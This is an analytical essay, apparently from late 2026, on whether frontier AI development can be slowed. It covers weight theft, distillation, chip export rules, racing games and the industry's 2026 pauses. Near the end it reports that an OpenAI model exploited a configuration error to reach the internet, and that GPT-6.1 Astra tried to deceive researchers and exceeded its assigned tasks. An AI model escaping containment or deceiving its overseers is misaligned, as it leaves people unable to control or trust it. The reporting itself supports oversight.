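In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from hacking and bribery to tampering with equipment before a company buys it. They set out five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They thought no AI company could yet reach the highest level, and that reaching it would probably take years and government help. More immediately, they advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and watch for employees who might steal them or give in to threats.

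The size of the file offers some protection. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 16 hours to copy the 744 gigabytes of GLM-5.2's 8-bit version. If the developer limited the machines that hold the weights to sending out one megabyte a second, copying would take more than eight days, giving security staff much more time to notice. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, so a limit set well above normal traffic need not affect customers. The limit would not stop someone from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out of the building.

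### How far behind the followers are

Researchers estimate the combined effect of these routes by measuring how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models overall. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. It counted the leading model as clearly better unless the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of many random samples of the test results. The average lag was four months. This threshold is generous to open-weight models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required them to have the higher score outright.

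The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, similarly criticises early claims that open models had caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune.

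AISI measures only hacking ability. The four-month lag it found for GLM-5.2 came from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with ten years' experience. It also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

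| What the tests measure | Who measured it | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter method |
| Hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
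| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so their figures for hacking do not show that the lag grew between July and October, though it could have. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Comparing countries instead of types of model gives a wider range. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI.

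Predictions about particular models have been less reliable than these averages. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios noted, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. But K3 fell well short of the best closed models in hacking tests run by the British and American governments, so Amodei's estimate of the hacking gap may have been more accurate than the headlines suggested.

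### Whether followers would slow down too

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese AI companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extract from American models. People who say that others will get there anyway usually assume instead that each company develops its capabilities independently. If Anthropic is right, slower progress at the frontier would slow the followers too, so a company that held back would delay other companies' models as well as its own.

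Some evidence suggests that followers depend on the leading companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot also fit the theory, as does the history of reasoning models, which followers built only after OpenAI had shown that they worked. Epoch AI points out that companies with a great deal of compute have made most of the important discoveries, partly because they can test ideas at full scale.

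A steady lag of a few months is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Followers could stay that far behind by copying the leaders, or because both groups use the same published research and increase their compute at similar rates. Followers also have their own ideas. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities and depends on compute. A lagging developer that could not train on its rivals' answers would therefore improve its existing models more slowly, but could still train a larger one if it had the chips.

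The catch-up formula roughly shows what would happen if every leading company stopped improving its models. Suppose a follower has a tenth of their compute. It might come close to the frontier within months by distilling the models already on sale, but then it would have no better model to learn from. If it had to make up the tenfold difference through more efficient training alone, it would need about two years at the threefold rate, or about ten months at the sixteenfold rate, before it could move ahead. In practice it would probably catch up sooner, because it could increase its budget and build on the distilled model instead of starting again. Followers would therefore slow down for a while, but one would overtake the leaders if the pause lasted long enough.

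Leading developers could also keep improving their models but stop selling access to the best ones. That would stop followers from distilling those models without slowing progress at the frontier, and it might already be having an effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one case of misuse that involved the company's most capable models, and that was a case of distillation. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners, so distillers had little chance to use either. Keeping models private would also deny them to paying customers and defenders.

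Any of these measures works much better if all the leading companies take it. If only one company slowed down or cut off access to its models, followers would lose very little, since they could learn from another company's model, as Moonshot has reportedly done.

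## Controlling spread through chips and computing power

A company that has learned a rival's methods, trained on its answers or even stolen its weights still needs many chips to train a better model. A government that cannot stop the knowledge from spreading can try to control the chips instead, as non-proliferation policy concentrates on fissile material. An input makes a good chokepoint if it is scarce, few suppliers make it, and officials can find and count it.

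### How well AI chips fit

AI chips have very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. This concentration extends the reach of American law, because the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. For example, a server assembled in Taiwan and bound for Malaysia can need an American licence.

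Chips are also scarce, unlike model weights. A million people can use copies of the same file, but a chip busy with one customer's work is unavailable to others. New chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build.

A cluster's computing power is easy to calculate, since each type of chip has a known speed, but inspectors can find large clusters more easily than small ones. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of them need well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and the building work shows up in satellite photographs. A cluster of 750 needs about one megawatt and fits in a room of an ordinary data centre, so officials depend on records of who bought the chips and who uses them to find it.

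### The rental gap

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. In 2023 it barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording left open whether a Chinese company could rent chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Data centres then multiplied near China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

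In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence, with some exceptions, to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also covered the weights of the largest closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Chinese companies continued to rent computing power.

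### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally abolished the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one, which took effect on 19 November. The new rule's stated purpose is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre's customer is a foreign subsidiary of such a company.

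The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which The Business Times gives as roughly 750 H100s. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score comes out the same either way. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, and some 330 of them reach the threshold. The limit therefore adjusts automatically to faster chips, but not to better training methods.

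BIS anticipated several ways round the rule. Linked data centres that work as one pool count as a single centre, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the rule. Hiring a foreign company to rent the chips and train the model on a Chinese company's behalf does not avoid it either. Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can need authorisation if their owner later starts providing that much computing to a restricted customer. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that rank social media posts.

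Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them monthly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that chips sent to these five countries were more likely than normal to be diverted elsewhere. A separate requirement covers shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

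Operators that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to BIS guidance reported by VOA. BIS will consider each request individually, so some Chinese customers may keep their access after that date.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS maintains that this renting has been illegal since 2023 where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's computing, and it has urged offenders to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. A data centre that sued BIS could cite both the bill and the earlier advice.

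### Early signs from Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two leading Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. It missed that date and hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one person familiar with the matter said the rule could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

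Moonshot rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company said Moonshot expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, because China did not have enough spare capacity to replace it. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

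All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the claims about the rule are mostly predictions. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS may license larger ones.

Changes in what companies buy and sell are better evidence that the rule matters. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries on the list. Moonshot has also been looking harder for computers to rent in Europe. The threshold applies there too, so renting a large European cluster would also require a BIS licence.

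Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips depend less on overseas data centres than Moonshot and Alibaba do.

### Substitutes and smugglers

Chinese chips are the most obvious way around export controls. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors, but Triolo says Chinese manufacturers still struggle to supply enough capacity. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with the best American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign controls.

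If Chan is right, the United States is weakening its control over the chip supply by using it. The first limits on CFCs gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes, and limits on Nvidia chips give Chinese developers a similar reason to buy from Huawei, whose engineers learn from every large customer. But governments wanted the CFC substitutes to succeed, while the American government wants the Chinese substitutes for Nvidia chips to fail, or at least to take a long time to develop.

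Smuggling chips needs no new technology. At eight chips to a server, 750 H100s fill 94 servers, which weigh about 12 tonnes and would fit on one lorry. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some of the chips in deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. Nobody has established how many did, if any. At about $30,000 a chip, 1 per cent of that sum would buy 4,000 chips, about five times the threshold. *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports a warning from BIS that it may impose import restrictions or tougher licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may make governments more careful, but smugglers could still move chips through any country whose government is not.

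### What 750 chips can do

The threshold is low by frontier standards, but it still allows a good deal of training. Twelve million TPP amounts to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A well-managed large training run typically achieves 40 per cent of that, or about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

Moonshot published enough figures on Kimi K2 to estimate how much computing its training took. The model uses 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used, so the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that stayed just below the threshold could therefore have completed K2's final training run in under four months. But it would have struggled to do all the earlier experiments, which often take more computing than the final run.

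For now, 750 H100s are too few to train much larger models. The Diffusion Rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take those chips over ten years. But as training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. The table shows how long the same chips would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, at two of researchers' estimated rates of progress.

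| Start of training | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.6 years | 10.6 years |
| In one year | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| In two years | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| In three years | 5 months | 18 days |

By then the leading companies would have advanced further, so the limit could still keep a restricted company well behind them. It would prevent that company from gaining a particular dangerous ability for a few years at most. BIS could compensate by lowering the threshold every year, but each cut would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under a rule meant for AI developers.

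Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A company staying just below the threshold could rent 94 eight-chip servers of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and run a copy of GLM-5.2 on each. It could also rent the same number from a second, unconnected data centre, and from a third, because copies of a model do not need to communicate with one another. Splitting chips between data centres is much less useful for training, because the chips constantly exchange results and need very fast links.

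The rule does still less about weights that are already public. It can limit how many copies of GLM-5.2 a company based in China runs on American chips abroad, but a criminal in Ohio or Manchester needs no licence to run a single copy.

### What export law can reach

If export controls can still work after publication, as Khawam argues, governments need to know where in the chain from chip to user the law has any effect.

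| Point in the chain | American control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | Licences, since 2022 | Smuggling and Chinese chips |
| Rental of chips | The November 2026 rule | A fixed threshold and disputed authority |
| Weights of closed models | The Diffusion Rule, never enforced and now abolished | No standing control specific to weights |
| Access to hosted models | The June 2026 directive to Anthropic | Doubt whether access counts as an export |
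| Published weights | Exempt under the Diffusion Rule | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Services that run open-weight models | Liability for hosts, under discussion in 2026 | Private copies and foreign hosts |

The Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights because nobody can practically contain them once they are out, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a further exemption for any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If Meta or DeepSeek had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt too. This exemption follows the same logic as marginal risk, but each large open release would have reduced the number of models the rule covered.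 When it issued the rule, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria for control.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried controlling access instead, ordering Anthropic to keep two hosted models from foreign nationals. Mayer Brown (2026) considers it novel both to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. Foreign users received only the models' answers, and the weights never left Anthropic's control. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this amounts to releasing the technology, because BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily mean receiving the technology behind it. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Anthropic complied, and the government let it restore Fable 5 within three weeks but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved American institutions.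 Whether access to a hosted model legally counts as an export remained unresolved.

A law that stopped American developers from publishing weights would apply at the last point when control is possible, but it might be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover weights. It still treats restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a government block on publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way.

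Once a model's weights are published, the remaining targets are the companies that run it for others. Lawfare reports that American officials considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Governments can reach these companies' offices and bank accounts, so this measure could stop casual misuse, but it would also cut off a great many lawful users. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models.

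Controls on access also give foreign customers a reason to leave American providers. President Macron of France told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt the American companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Customers who share that worry can download and run a Chinese model themselves, which an American export order can't switch off.

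## Whether competitors can hold back

Export controls can only stop companies that lack chips, and a few companies already have enough to build the next frontier model. The saying's last premise is that each of these companies must keep building because someone else will if it doesn't. Whether that is a good reason to keep building depends on what a company would gain by building alone, what it would lose by being left behind, and how dangerous it thinks the model is.

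### Two games

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) presents the problem as a series of simple games. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. In the first game, companies A and B each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A company that builds alone takes everything its rival has, worth 10 units. If both build, neither takes anything. Each cell of the table gives A's result and then B's.

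| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by holding back. So A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

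In that game, AI is safe. Now suppose that if either company builds AI, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 10, whoever caused it. If there is no disaster, the old rules apply. The table gives the average results.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A company that builds alone loses 1 and has an even chance of winning or losing another 10, so on average it loses 1. A company that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 whether the rival wins or causes a disaster. The best choice is now to copy the other company. If B holds back, A does better by holding back (0) than by building (−1), and if B builds, A does better by building (−6) than by holding back (−10). This is an assurance game, in which neither company has a reason to switch alone, whether both are holding back or both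 are building. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will.

The tables differ only in the chance of disaster. If that chance is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is better than the zero from both holding back only when p is below 45 per cent. Building when the rival also builds is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back only when p is below 90 per cent. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45 per cent and an assurance game when it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, building is a mistake whatever the other company does.

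Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of building an AI. If each company loses 100 instead of 10 in a disaster, building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster reaches about 8 per cent, while the upper limit stays at 90 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. A company that shared this view would be close to the border between the two games.

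The companies may also disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, where a disaster means a loss of 10, A might think the chance of disaster is 10 per cent while B thinks it is 60. A will build whatever B does. B would much rather nobody built, but since A will, B's best choice is to build too. So one confident company can start a race among worried ones. Russell's description of chief executives who want to disarm but dare not do it alone fits an assurance game, provided it is true of all of them.

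### When one publisher is enough

In both games the companies want to beat each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises even among people who all want the same thing. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows about it.

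Publishing a model's weights is a decision of this kind, because one developer can make it for the whole world. Suppose that several developers have equally capable models, that publishing any of them would be a mistake, and that each developer has a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all n developers refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one publishes is

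1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that each developer errs | 1 developer | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |

The weights will probably get out even if none of the twenty developers is greedy or careless and each is right 19 times out of 20, because the most optimistic developer can release them without the others' agreement.

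The formula assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research, hire one another's staff and may use the same outside testers, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If all twenty followed one test report that had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5 per cent rather than 64. If they followed the report half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 35 per cent. Competition can increase the chance of a mistaken release by raising p, because a developer that expects a rival to publish an equivalent model sees little added risk in publishing its own.

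Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to talk to the others before acting or, if they can't, to defer to what the group would decide. If five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance of a mistaken release is 23 per cent when any of them can publish alone, but about 0.1 per cent when at least three must agree. But requiring all five to agree would block a beneficial publication 23 per cent of the time if each developer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting.

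### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace wrote her essay because people who feared that AI might kill everyone were still dismissing the idea of slowing it down. She thought they were picturing either sabotage or a treaty binding the whole world. She listed more ordinary methods, in which researchers choose other work, funders move their money, companies publish less of what helps their rivals, and governments limit the supply of chips.

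She also argues that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of human beings, even though it might make a country more competitive, and countries have held back without an explicit agreement. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, when bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. This is less convincing for AI in 2026 than it was when she wrote, because companies are now spending hundreds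 of billions of dollars on AI, and penicillin had no comparable investment in 1930.

Her argument about self-interest is stronger. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it. Likewise, if AI is very likely to kill the people who build it, they have no reason to build it, and good information would be enough to stop them. In the game, this holds when the danger is above 90 per cent. Below that, the companies also have to trust one another.

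Grace gives several answers to the usual objection that a slowdown would give the lead to whoever cares least about safety. On that view, only careful developers would heed the warnings, so the most powerful AI would end up with the wrong company or government. Grace replies that if nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, it makes little difference who builds it first. A careful developer's safety research may also help its rivals. She tests this in a model where each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, an unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work passes to the other. The careful side does best by putting all its effort into safety, because this work brings the winner halfway to full safety, even though the careful side then has no chance of finishing first.

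Grace says these models "probably aren't very good", and the result depends on the rival using the safety work. Someone who thinks the rival would ignore it, or would use a safe AI to impose a dictatorship, can still reasonably prefer to race. The objection is weaker if followers depend on the leaders, as Anthropic claims its Chinese rivals do, because followers would then slow down when the leaders did, at least for a while.

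Another objection is that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterwards. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, a company that stops training for two years and then uses the same compute as before gets the equivalent of a run nine times larger. At sixfold a year, it gets the equivalent of one 36 times larger. The jump could take everyone by surprise, whereas steady progress gives people time to adapt. Grace finds this plausible but thinks the argument could count for or against a pause. The jump would be smaller if the pause also limited experiments and chip production. A government could also make companies increase the size of their runs in steps when they resume.

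A related worry is that slowing down now would waste a limited opportunity. If safety research works best on the most advanced models, and a leading company can slow down for only a few months before rivals catch up, it might do better to wait until its models are close to dangerous. But it would have to recognise the right moment and be willing to stop.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected that campaigning for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace has mostly proved right on the second point, since several researchers at the leading companies now want to go further than their employers. She only tentatively favours slowing AI down. Her main claim is that people rejected the idea before they had thought about it.

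### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce "a decent slow-down". In 2026 many of those leaders said publicly that they were convinced.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company in either game would behave this way if it expected its rivals to build.

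In the summer, both leading American companies stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in an August post that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses are weak evidence that competitors can hold back, because a company has its own reasons to stop work after an accident, whatever its rivals are doing.

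On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Employees of AI companies supported a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 23 September the heads of two leading companies told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

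By then OpenAI had paused training again. That month one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

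In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model that it had meant to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The decision kept one flawed model off the market but delayed the next by only a few weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because one that ignores its users' instructions would have been a bad product.

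Anthropic then went further than its February policy required. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety before it began. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 other employees. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

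This is the best example so far of a leading company holding back while its rivals carried on. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so the announcement was a small test of Russell's view that investors would remove a chief executive who slowed down. But six weeks is short, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up part of the lost time.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which it sets a good example at the frontier and competition for staff and customers makes others follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this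 can work, but he objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set the example, and so encourages others to race as well.

### From promises to rules

The companies now say voluntary restraint is not enough. Amodei's second essay proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside each company. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and could let the government block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He replied that Amodei's plan was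 "regulatory capture", because only big companies can absorb the cost of such rules.

Sacks has a point, since a rule that slows everybody down also protects whoever is ahead. But that doesn't prove the leaders are insincere. In an assurance game, a company that wants to hold back will ask for a rule that binds its rivals, and so will a company that only wants to keep newcomers out, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive. Sacrifices a company makes before the rule exists are better evidence, and so far Anthropic has given up at least six weeks.

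A private agreement between the companies would raise a legal problem too. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) are among the lawyers advising on this, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

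Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones limits how fast anyone may train a more capable model.

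The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also stop development of the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By the end of November, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it. Republicans lost ground in the November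 elections, which may improve its chances a little, but President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

An American pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their nearly identical statements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models,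 Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

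People who think a slowdown is impossible often assume that the United States would agree to one if China did. Grace found this hopeful, because it would mean China could propose a joint slowdown and expect America to accept. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took those positions at the November summit, which does not fit that expectation. But Xi was not offering to stop training frontier models, so nobody has yet tested how either government would respond to such an offer.

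### What rivals would have to verify

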